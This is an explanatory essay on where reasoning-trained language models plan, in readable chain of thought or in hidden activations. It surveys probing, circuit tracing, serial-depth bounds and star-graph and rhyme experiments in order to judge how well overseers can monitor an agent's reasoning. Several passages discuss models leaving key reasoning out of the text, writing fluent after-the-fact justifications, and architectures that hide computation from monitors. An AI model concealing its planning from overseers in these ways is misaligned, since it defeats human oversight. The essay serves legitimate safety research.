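# Where reasoning-trained language models plan: in written chain of thought or in hidden computation

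## The places where a language model can plan

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to get these models to write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer or act. Reasoning-trained models now also work as agents that read files, run programs and may take hundreds of steps on one task. People can read the chain of thought, but they have no comparable way to read the arithmetic inside the network that produces each word of it. How much an overseer learns from reading therefore depends on whether an agent plans in the text or in the arithmetic, and researchers disagree about that.

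### Tokens, layers and stored states

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. The network turns every token into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and passes that state up through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new states from the layer below. *Latent Debate* (2025), a paper on interpreting these states, gives the rule in one line:

h(n, l) = f( h(1, l−1), …, h(n, l−1) )

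Here h(n, l) is the state of the n-th token at layer l. It depends only on the states of that token and earlier tokens at layer l − 1. Through attention, each position scores the earlier positions for relevance and takes a weighted average of their contents. After the final layer, the network turns the last token's state into a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and the numbers computed along the way are called activations.

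The new token then joins the input and another pass begins. To avoid recomputing all the earlier tokens, the software stores two vectors for each of them at every layer: a key, which later positions match against, and a value, which they read out. This store, called the KV cache, preserves hidden information between passes. Information computed by layer 20 while the network produces one token is available to layer 21 while it produces the next, even though the information doesn't appear in the text.

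But that information moves only across token positions and up through the layers. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only if the network emits a token and takes it in again as input. Much of the argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) rests on this constraint, because it means any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text somewhere.

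A token of text can hold much less information than a hidden state. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts a token at about 15 bits and a hidden state of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers at 40,960 bits, about 2,700 times as much. We can infer little from these capacities about how much room a plan needs, and a plan for a week's programming fits on a page.

Nearly all leading models use this design, the transformer. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) kept it for its V4 series, which accepts a million tokens of input. At that length, the larger V4 model's KV cache is a tenth the size of its predecessor's.

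### Reasoning training and the agent loop

DeepSeek's report also describes how the company trains a reasoning model. After the network has learned from ordinary text, the company fine-tunes separate copies, each on good examples from one field, such as mathematics, coding or agent work. It then trains each copy with a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimisation. The copy writes several attempts at the same problem, a reward scores each attempt, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. Finally, the company trains a single model to imitate all the specialised copies.

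In the plain version of this recipe, the reward depends only on the result. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to activations in this respect, since training shapes both only through their contribution to a rewarded answer. If longer reasoning ends in right answers more often, the model learns to write longer reasoning. The reward does not directly keep the reasoning complete or even legible, and any legibility comes largely from language habits the model learned earlier.

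An agent is such a model inside a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that drives Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A surrounding program, the harness, assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model writes some reasoning and then either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model writes a final message.

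Each new Codex prompt contains the old one as an exact prefix, so the server can reuse its earlier computation. This saves time but adds no separate memory, since the same model could recompute the stored keys and values from the same tokens. Codex can carry a plan forward in other ways. It gives the model an update_plan tool for keeping a task list. It also passes along earlier reasoning in an encrypted form that OpenAI's servers can decrypt, together with a readable summary. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter one that includes an opaque item which, in Bolin's words, "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". A plan can therefore be stored outside any single forward pass in a form the user can't read.

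### What counts as planning

Here, planning means choosing a present step because of a represented future step or goal. That causal link is hard to establish. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads some property from a model's activations, and find that it can predict what the model will write later. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that this isn't enough to show planning. For example, a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict many tokens ahead, even though it does no planning.

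One definition of latent planning, the kind that happens in activations without being written, sets two conditions. The model's representation of a later word or concept must cause it to produce that word, and must also cause it to produce a context in which the word fits. The standard example is "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". In "The capital of Texas is Austin", by contrast, a model may well represent Austin by the time it reaches "Texas", but it would write "is" regardless, so the early representation doesn't count as planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) turns the same idea into a procedure that finds the internal feature for the future token, subtracts it, lets the model continue writing, and checks that the next token and at least one of the tokens in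 between change.

The same standard applies to text. A to-do list in a chain of thought is externalised planning only if the later steps depend on it. Researchers can test this by altering the list and observing what the agent does.

### A failing test

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a shop's billing code. The test expects a total of 10.04, but the code returns 10.05. The agent runs the test, opens the file that adds up the prices and finds that it rounds every item before summing. In its chain of thought, it writes that it should round only once, at the end, and check refunds afterwards because the refund module calls the same function. It rewrites the file, beginning with a line that imports a library for decimal arithmetic. It then runs all the tests, finds that a refund test now fails, fixes that too and reports back.

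Parts of this plan could be in different places. The goal is in the programmer's message, near the start of the prompt, where every forward pass can attend to it. The decision to check refunds is in the chain of thought, and perhaps in the task list as well. The import line is a candidate for latent planning. If the agent never mentioned the library in its reasoning, it wrote line one because of something it was going to need on line forty. Repairing the refund test may have required no plan at all, since the agent could read what to do next in the error message.

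Deleting the sentence about refunds would be informative but not decisive. If the agent still checked the refunds, the plan might also have been in its activations, or the agent might have worked it out again from the code. Some designs add other places to plan, such as filler tokens without content that a model writes before its answer, or layers that it runs several times before it outputs a word.

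Discussions of hidden reasoning tend to conflate three questions: where the computation happens, where the decision becomes fixed, and where the goal is kept over time. The answers can differ within one task. For example, an agent might diagnose a rounding bug in twenty written steps after settling at the start on which file to edit, while its goal remains in an earlier message that it never restates.

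Most recent measurements concern when the model decides, and their results conflict. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two small reasoning models to predict whether the model would end up calling a tool. Before the first reasoning token, the probes already scored above 0.9 on both benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pushing the activations towards or away from a tool call reversed the choice in up to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the chain of thought often contained a fluent argument for the new choice. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studied models that may act or abstain, found nearly the opposite timing. Until three quarters of the way through the reasoning, its probes did no better than a baseline that used only the text, but they reached 0.976 by the end. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026)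 places the decision between these two. In mathematics problems, it finds a point before which the model is undecided and after which further reasoning seems to have no effect on the answer.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that just before a model names a candidate answer, its hidden state must contain whatever it needs to write that name, so a probe may be picking up the coming word rather than a settled choice. That objection has less force before reasoning starts, when no candidate is about to appear. But a probe could also succeed because the tools in the prompt plainly don't fit the request, in which case any reader could predict the outcome. The steering result is therefore the stronger part of Esakkiraja and colleagues' evidence. Even so, it concerns a yes-or-no choice about whether to call a tool, which is far less specific than a plan to check the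 refund module four steps later.

### The main positions

Korbak and colleagues argue that for sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand what it writes there. They distinguish this necessity from a propensity to reason in text even when the task doesn't require it, a habit that training could remove. They also acknowledge that a model might write down a harmless-looking part of its reasoning and leave out the part an overseer most wants to see.

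On the opposing view, the written text is only a partial record of the model's reasoning. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, compares three hypotheses: that hidden-state trajectories carry multi-step reasoning, that the written words carry it, and that extra serial computation explains most of the gains, whatever form it takes. Wang favours the first, citing probes that read answers before they appear in the text and interventions on activations that change how well a model reasons. Despite the title, Wang offers the latent view only as a default working hypothesis and admits that many of the supporting experiments did not hold the amount of computation constant. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*, start from the view that language is a low-dimensional projection of thought. They build a model that plans in hidden states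 and uses a separate decoder to put the results into words. Ordinary written reasoning scored higher than this model in all their main comparisons.

A more skeptical view is that intermediate tokens help without being reasoning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) trained transformers from scratch on solution traces that a formal solver could check. Models trained on corrupted traces, whose steps had nothing to do with the problem, performed about as well as models trained on correct traces, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Reinforcement learning then raised the accuracy of the solutions without making the traces any more valid. This clearly shows that traces can be useful without meaning what they appear to mean. It is less clear how far the result applies to large models, which already have a thorough command of ordinary language when reasoning training begins.

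Others expect the answer to vary with the task and the model. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared what a probe could read from a model's activations with what a second model could infer from the text so far. On MMLU, a set of mostly recall questions, the probe could read DeepSeek-R1's final answer long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probe and the second model progressed at almost the same rate, with a gap of 0.012 compared with 0.417 on MMLU. The contrast was weaker for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with gaps of 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.435 on MMLU. Larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family also tended to have their answers available earlier, so a larger model may not need written reasoning for a question that a smaller one has to work through in text.

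These positions conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Korbak and colleagues make a claim about tasks above some threshold of difficulty, and Wang's default applies to ordinary settings where nothing forces the model to write out its steps. Wang lists inspectable tool plans among the exceptions, and a coding agent's work consists largely of tool calls. In practice, they disagree about where the threshold lies for the tasks that agents now do. The disagreement with Valmeekam and colleagues is about whether the content of the text matters when its length is held constant. Better scores from longer reasoning don't settle either question. For example, DeepSeek reports that its smaller V4 model comes close to the larger one on reasoning tasks when it is allowed to write more, and every position above can explain that result.

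### The idea of a compact planner

Where a model plans also bears on an older claim in alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of arguments, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute claims that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated cognitive machines work, and why general intelligence exists instead of a heap of unrelated tricks. Applied to agency, this suggests a compact, general algorithm that can produce plans for a wide range of goals. Yudkowsky also writes that human words only trace the thoughts behind them.

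If training has put a general planning algorithm into the weights and it runs within forward passes, the model could plan toward a goal that appears nowhere in the text. But the general planner might instead be the whole loop of writing text and reading it back, with the network computing short steps and the text holding intermediate results. In that case, no single pass would contain the planner, and editing the text would change its working memory.

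Finding that a model looks ahead to "accountant" doesn't distinguish these cases, because a narrow trick for choosing articles would produce the same result. Better evidence for a compact planner would be one internal mechanism that serves many tasks and produces a suitable new plan when an experimenter changes the goal. Both pictures could also be wrong. *Searching for Search*, an essay on looking for search algorithms inside neural networks, says that researchers lack a good general account of what search is and have little idea which algorithms to expect a network to learn.

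## How much sequential reasoning fits in one forward pass

If a planner runs inside a single forward pass, the number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can take. Each layer processes every token in the context at once, so the network can do a lot of work in parallel. But a step that needs the result of an earlier step has to happen in a later layer.

Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers. If it has worked out half of a calculation by layer 20, six layers remain for the other half, whether the next step happens at the same token or 5,000 tokens later, because attention carries results to later tokens but never to earlier layers.

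If the same model writes a 10,000-token chain of thought, its longest sequence of dependent steps crosses 260,000 layers. But that sequence must pass through a written token at least once every 26 layers.

A token from a vocabulary of 130,000 conveys at most log₂(130,000), or about 17 bits. (The earlier figure of 15 bits fits a vocabulary of about 32,000.) All 10,000 tokens together carry at most 170,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes, about as much as four of the hidden states described earlier could hold. The real figure is lower, because in fluent text most words are very unlikely at any given point. But one short word, such as "refunds", can be enough for the next pass to look up details that are already in the prompt. A large intermediate result that exists only in the upper layers is harder to pass on, because the model would have to spell it out over many tokens.

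### What the theorems prove

Computer scientists have made this argument precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of simple gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. These circuits may use AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1.

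*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) builds on earlier proofs that a transformer answering directly can compute only functions in TC⁰. These proofs assume that the number of layers stays fixed as inputs get longer and that the network stores numbers with limited precision. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC⁰.

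TC⁰ includes some demanding problems, such as multiplying long numbers and sorting lists. It probably doesn't include tasks where each step changes a state that the next step depends on. For example, suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps the cups n times. Tracking the ball is easy if you note its position after every swap, but computer scientists don't expect any constant-depth circuit to do it for every n.

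A chain of thought gives the model a place for those notes. Feng and colleagues, in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), put the question as a comparison: can a transformer express the answer to a problem directly, and can it express a written solution? Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), found that the gain depends on how many tokens the model may write for an input of length n:

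- With about log n tokens, the model stays within L, the class of problems that need only logarithmic memory, which is fairly close to TC⁰.
- With a number of tokens proportional to n, it can recognise every regular language, meaning every pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check from left to right. The cup puzzle is of this kind.
- With a polynomial number of tokens, it can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) notes in summarising the result, it assumes that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length.

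For polynomially many steps, Li and colleagues get a larger class, P/poly, because their construction allows a different network for each input length. In the usual proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The text records the machine's state and tape contents, and each forward pass computes the next move.

Planning appears to need depth. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites a 1987 result on Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with input size can't solve the planning problem for these processes.

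These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, while any real task has a fixed size. If the conjectures hold, any given network will fail at some number of swaps, but the theorems don't establish whether that number is 20 or 20 million. The conjectures are also unproven, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* says only that the larger classes are "believed to be significantly more powerful" than TC⁰. Finally, the results concern what a network could compute with some setting of its weights. Merrill and Sabharwal explicitly leave aside whether training would find those weights.

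### Counting the steps in a real network

To get a number for an actual model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, define opaque serial depth. They treat the network as a circuit whose gates either combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to one number. The depth of the network is then

Depth(f) = the minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

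where f is the function the network computes and C may have only polynomially many gates for the network's number of parameters. Without that restriction, a giant lookup table of every possible input would make any function look shallow. To get the opaque depth, they mark the points in the computation that people can read, such as the tokens, and measure the longest path that doesn't pass through one of them.

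Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so the published values are upper bounds, found by counting the steps in one particular circuit. Most of those steps are additions. Gemma 3 1B represents each token with 1,152 numbers, so a single matrix multiplication takes one round of multiplying and 11 rounds of adding if the circuit adds the products in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on.

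The same logic gives the step counts for the other operations in a layer. In most of the model's layers, attention covers the last 512 tokens and takes 71 steps. The feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, takes 28. Four normalisations, which rescale the numbers, take 17 each, and two additions bring the layer's total to 169. The model has 22 such layers, plus four that attend to the whole context and take 181 steps each. Reading in the token and producing the output add 48 steps, for a total of 4,490.

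The table gives the values for the whole Gemma 3 family at maximum context length. The automatic counts come from a program the team released. It overestimates by about 28% because it misses some shortcuts. The last column uses a much coarser unit, counting four heavy operations per layer, which matters for a criterion discussed below.

| Model | Layers | Serial depth, by hand | Serial depth, automatic | Heavy operations |
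|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 | 104 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 | 136 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 | 192 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 | 248 |

The program gave only 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model that uses about as many parameters per token as Gemma 3 12B. Such a model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that these models are probably shallower than ordinary ones. But their test model has 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and they measured it at 512 tokens of context instead of 128,000, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the mixture-of-experts design.

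The absolute numbers depend heavily on the counting rules. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values and run more of the operations in parallel. By their count, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954, less than half the earlier figure for the same model. For a standard transformer, they give the approximation

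depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the hidden state and S is the context length, with both logarithms rounded up. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the width adds only four steps per layer and doubling the context adds one. So a model can become much larger, and take in far more text, without being able to think for much longer between tokens.

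Sheffield and colleagues find that depth in open models has grown with roughly the fourth root of the parameters used per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to double only every three to four years. Among open models that reason in a written chain of thought, they found none with a depth above 17,000 steps. The larger DeepSeek V4 model has a greater measured depth than similar designs, but 12,200 of its steps come from repeatedly rescaling small tables of 16 numbers, which involves no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their measure because the rescaling couldn't hold any reasoning. The exceptions that worry them are designs that rerun layers or feed hidden states back in, because each repetition adds to the depth.

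A low depth doesn't guarantee that people can follow the text. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model originally learned it from human material and later training didn't directly repurpose it, even if reinforcement learning has since made the chain of thought garbled. They chose this rule so that a company can calculate the depth before training starts. The depth is therefore an upper limit on how much serial work can bypass the text, and doesn't measure how well the text describes the rest.

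### How low a bound would have to be

In *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed 100,000 serial operations as the depth of hidden reasoning that should worry an overseer. On his criterion, an AI primarily uses text only if every path longer than that passes through words some human reader could understand, even if they aren't an honest account of the reasoning. The AI must also use at least a million serial operations per answer, which limits the criterion to systems that think at length.

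Roger counts only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications, two for each attention block and two for each feed-forward block. One forward pass of GPT-3, released in 2020, has about 400 of them. A model could therefore run 250 such passes in a row without readable text before it reached the threshold of 100,000 serial operations. Roger supposes that a human neuron takes a millisecond to respond, so a brain would perform 100,000 serial operations in 100 seconds. At that rate, one pass of GPT-3 corresponds to 0.4 seconds of human thought.

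Models' depths can be compared only if they were measured by the same method. Gemma 3 1B, for example, has a depth of 104 in Roger's operations, 1,954 by Sheffield and colleagues' count and 4,490 by Google DeepMind's. For this reason, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that companies disclose their models' depth as a multiple of some open model's. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar comparison after press reports that the company's Astra model reuses its layers. He said that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The statement helps rule out a large jump, though OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth.

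The researcher Geoffrey Irving doubts that bounds like these offer much protection. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Irving's report that the circuit complexity experts he has asked about the argument so far agree that limiting a circuit's depth rules out a lot only if the limit is very low. Irving calls a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound", which the essay takes to mean hundreds of layers.

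The theorems partly support Irving. They distinguish problems that need a fixed depth from those whose required depth grows with the input, but at realistic sizes this distinction nearly disappears. It takes about 20 doublings to get from one token to a million, so a 100-layer network has five layers for each doubling. Many tasks that look serial also have fast parallel solutions. Suppose each of 1,000 people in a line knows only who is directly in front of them. If everyone asks that person who is in front of them, everyone learns who is two places ahead. If everyone then asks the person two places ahead who is two places ahead of them, everyone learns who is four places ahead. Ten such rounds cover the whole line. A network that learned this method could follow very long chains in a few dozen layers.

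Roger's threshold separates ordinary transformers from designs that could reason for thousands of hidden steps, but I wouldn't treat it as a safety margin. A model far below it could still work out a fairly elaborate plan between two tokens. Whether models do this depends on what they learn, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Path-finding on star graphs

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested how many planning steps language models can learn to take within one forward pass. Their task uses a star graph, in which several branches of equal length extend from a central node. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, with the central node as the start and the end of one branch as the target. It must immediately name the first node on the way to the target.

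Suppose a graph has three branches of three nodes each, with the connections 1–8, 7–3, 9–4, 5–1, 7–2, 6–11, 2–9, 3–6 and 7–5. The start is 7 and the target is 8. Node 7 connects to 3, 2 and 5, and nothing about those nodes shows which one leads to 8, so a guess is right a third of the time. It is more reliable to work backwards from 8, which connects only to 1. The other connection from 1 leads to 5, and 5 connects to the start. The answer is 5, found in three lookups that each needed the result of the one before. The same method takes more lookups when the branches are longer.

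The researchers trained each model on graphs of a single depth and rewarded only the final answer, so a model couldn't learn the method on easy graphs first. They counted a depth as solved if the model did clearly better than chance for at least one number of branches, which is a lenient standard.

| Model | Greatest depth solved | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 8 layers | 3 | Trained from scratch |
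| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3 | Fine-tuned |
| Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3 8B | 4 | Fine-tuned |
| Qwen 3 32B and GPT-4o | 5 | Fine-tuned |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | Examples in the prompt, reasoning switched off |

Increasing model size from 1.6 million parameters to that of GPT-4o added only two more steps. Larger models did handle many branches better. The small transformer couldn't solve problems with ten branches even at depth three, which the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved perfectly.

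The limit doesn't seem to come from the number of layers, since the small transformer still failed at depth four when Xu and colleagues gave it 16 or 32 layers instead of eight. Models could also use the method on graphs deeper than those they could learn it from. Models trained on graphs of depth six, seven or eight never beat chance, but those trained at depth five could solve some graphs as deep as eight. When they failed on deeper graphs, they often named a node on the correct branch but at the wrong distance along it, as if they had started working backwards and stopped too soon.

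Training on a mixture of depths makes a much larger difference. Xu and colleagues contrast their results with a 2025 study by Saparov and colleagues, who trained small transformers on shallow and deep graphs together. Those models planned almost perfectly over at least 15 steps in a single pass. Each extra step repeats an operation the model has already learned, so it can extend what it learned on shallow graphs to deeper ones. When all the training graphs have depth six, a model that has learned four of the six lookups scores no better than one that has learned none.

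Written reasoning also removed the difficulty. When the researchers trained a model to write out the backward search, it learned to solve graphs of depth 20 within 20 training updates. The improvement could have come from writing the steps, from seeing examples of correct ones, or from both. In another experiment, the researchers taught the small transformer the written method and then gradually removed the text. It could then solve two-branch graphs up to depth six without writing anything. It had previously failed at depth four, so part of the benefit came from being taught the method.

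The figures for OpenAI's models are less certain than those for the open ones. GPT-4o had only 100 training examples, and the researchers tested both it and GPT-5.4 on 100 graphs per setting, compared with 2,048 for the Qwen models. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 passed the strict statistical test up to depth five. At depth six it still scored above chance for every number of branches, but never by enough to pass, so it might well have passed with more test graphs. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and OpenAI has since released the more capable GPT-6 Astra.

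Xu and colleagues see the ceiling they found as support for monitoring chains of thought, since models that can't discover deep hidden plans would have to write them out. The argument is strongest for problems that resemble their training setup, where only a complete solution earns reward. It is weaker for ordinary training data, which is more like Saparov and colleagues' mixture of easy and hard versions of the same problem. But reasoning training lets a model write its steps down, so it has less need to learn to do them internally.

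A model also doesn't have to search for a plan that it can recall. In the billing example, an experienced programmer would know to round once at the end, and a model that has read a lot of code may know it too. Noticing the danger to refunds takes a short search with two lookups, from the failing test to the function that adds up prices, and then to the other module that calls it. If links in code are about as hard to follow as links in a star graph, even the smallest model in these experiments could do this without writing anything.

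## Plans held in activations while a model writes

The star-graph experiments measured what a model can work out before it writes its first word. But an agent is usually partway through a text, where a hidden plan would have to shape the words leading up to some later point. Researchers often study this with rhyming couplets, because the rhyme restricts only the last word of the second line. A model can improvise until the rhyme is due, or it can choose the rhyming word early and write a line that leads to it, and the finished couplet may look the same either way.

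### Finding a plan and testing whether the model uses it

Suppose a model continues "She felt a sudden sense of fright," with a line that ends in "night". A researcher can train a probe on the hidden state at the line break to test whether the model already represented "night" at that point. The probe multiplies the state by a learned matrix and turns the result into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. If it predicts the final word well on new poems, the state contains information about the rhyme.

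Information about the coming rhyme may be present at a line break without affecting what the model writes. When the line ends in "fright", attention may have copied the sound of that word into the line break's hidden state, where no later computation reads it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) therefore distinguishes planning-compatible representations from causally active planning sites. A position has a planning-compatible representation if a probe can read the coming rhyme from it much better than from other positions. It is a causally active planning site only if replacing its hidden state changes the rhyme to match the replacement.

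Activation patching tests for the second property. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copies the hidden state at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run. When Ma and Rui did this at the last word of the first line, the model continued "and hoped that someone would appear". Nothing else in the run would have led the model to rhyme with "fear", so later computation must have used the copied state.

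Steering is a cruder intervention. It adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, such as the average difference between its activations on poems with one rhyme and on poems with another. If the vector is large enough, the model may respond to a signal it would never normally receive. Suppressing a representation is a useful check because it shows whether the model was relying on it.

All these methods require the researcher to know roughly what to look for. Circuit tracing starts from the model's output and works backwards. Individual neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, so researchers train a substitute for each feed-forward block, called a transcoder:

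z = f(W₁h + b₁), output ≈ W₂z + b₂

Here h is the block's input, W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned, f is a simple function such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, and z is a long list of features. Training keeps most features at zero on any given input, so each one tends to stand for a single concept, which people can name by reading the texts that activate it most. The researcher then calculates how much each feature raised or lowered the other features and the output word's score, which gives a graph of the substitute network. To test whether the graph also describes the real model, the researcher has to change the features in the real model and observe what it writes.

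### Rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, using a substitute network with 30 million features. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

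When the researchers traced the word "rabbit" back through the model, they found that much of the circuit was at the line break, before the second line had begun. The end of "grab it" activated features for the rhyming sound, and these activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features then fed into features at the end of the second line that made the model write "rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for rhyme and meaning combining at the last moment.

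The planned word also affected the words before it. The team traced "like" and found that the "rabbit" features had activated a group of features for comparisons, which raised the probability of "like". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed its wording to suit "habit" instead.

The researchers then suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" found in a different poem. They tried this at each token, and it changed the final word only when applied at the line break. This result is hard to explain if the feature simply makes "green" more likely wherever it is active.

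Finally, they let the model rewrite the whole line while they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. Across 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line leads naturally to "green" but doesn't rhyme with "light", so the injected word had overridden the rhyme scheme that normally selects the candidates. One of the successes listed for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

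The carrot couplet meets both of the earlier conditions for latent planning, since the "rabbit" features shape the last word and the words leading up to it. It is less clear how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the substitute network may lack features for some words. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the published cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, without claiming to show how common they are.

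### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Emmanuel Ameisen, who worked on the Haiku study, and Michael Hanna then looked for the model size at which this ability appears. They tested Qwen-3, a family of open models, at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest task was choosing between "a" and "an" after descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is".

Of the 458 descriptions, 353 need "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The share of "an" cases that the models got right rose steadily through the 4-billion and 8-billion models, but passed 80% only at 14 billion parameters.

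The smaller models' mistakes weren't all due to missing knowledge. In another task, the prompt said that there were five dogs and that four of them left, and the model had to continue "Now there". Models below 8 billion parameters mostly failed to write "is" and produced sentences such as "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but the result didn't affect the verb.

Circuit tracing showed features for "accountant" active at the word "is", and these fed into features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set the "accountant" features to zero, the models did worse on descriptions that need "an" but hardly worse on those that need "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default and the model has to look ahead only when it should write "an" instead. Multiplying the features by five corrected many of the failures, even in the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. These models seem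 to have a rudimentary form of the same mechanism, but it often fails to activate.

The "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" largely through the intermediate features that select an article, rather than directly because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the feature while holding all the others fixed, so that it could act only directly on the output. The effect was then much weaker, and the boost harmed performance as often as it helped. One could still argue that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, which would involve no planning, but it's hard to argue the same for "is 1", where they found a similar mechanism.

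### Couplets in open models

Hanna and Ameisen then tested the Qwen-3 models on couplets, using 985 opening lines. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. Its circuit differed from Haiku's. In "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid", it wrote most of the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of the line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused it to attend to "stayed", retrieve its sound and search for a matching word.

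To test for planning, the researchers intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original rhyme and boosting those for another. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which they count as forward planning. To check whether the model had also worded the next line to suit the new rhyme, they removed the last word from both the steered and original versions of that line and had the steered model complete each. It produced the new rhyme equally often in both cases, so the new wording did little to make that rhyme more likely.

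A few circuits contained something more like a local plan, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen added such features to the activations while a model continued a children's story, larger models more often built a suitable phrase around the word. But these features occurred in only a small minority of couplets, and the effect depended heavily on steering strength.

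Ma and Rui tested 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Their probes could often predict the coming rhyme word from activations at the line break, on average eight tokens before the word. The probes were more accurate at the line break than at the next position, and this gap grew with model size. In ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead was no more accurate than guessing from word frequencies.

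Patching gave very different results. The table shows how often the model used the other prompt's rhyme when the researchers copied that prompt's hidden states at all layers for one position. Each figure comes from 100 samples, 20 for each of five pairs of prompts.

| Model | State copied at the last word | State copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
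| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3 27B used information stored at the line break. When Ma and Rui copied activations one layer at a time, the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line up to about layer 30, and on the line break after that. The effect at the line break peaked at 63% in layer 33 (confidence interval 48% to 78%).

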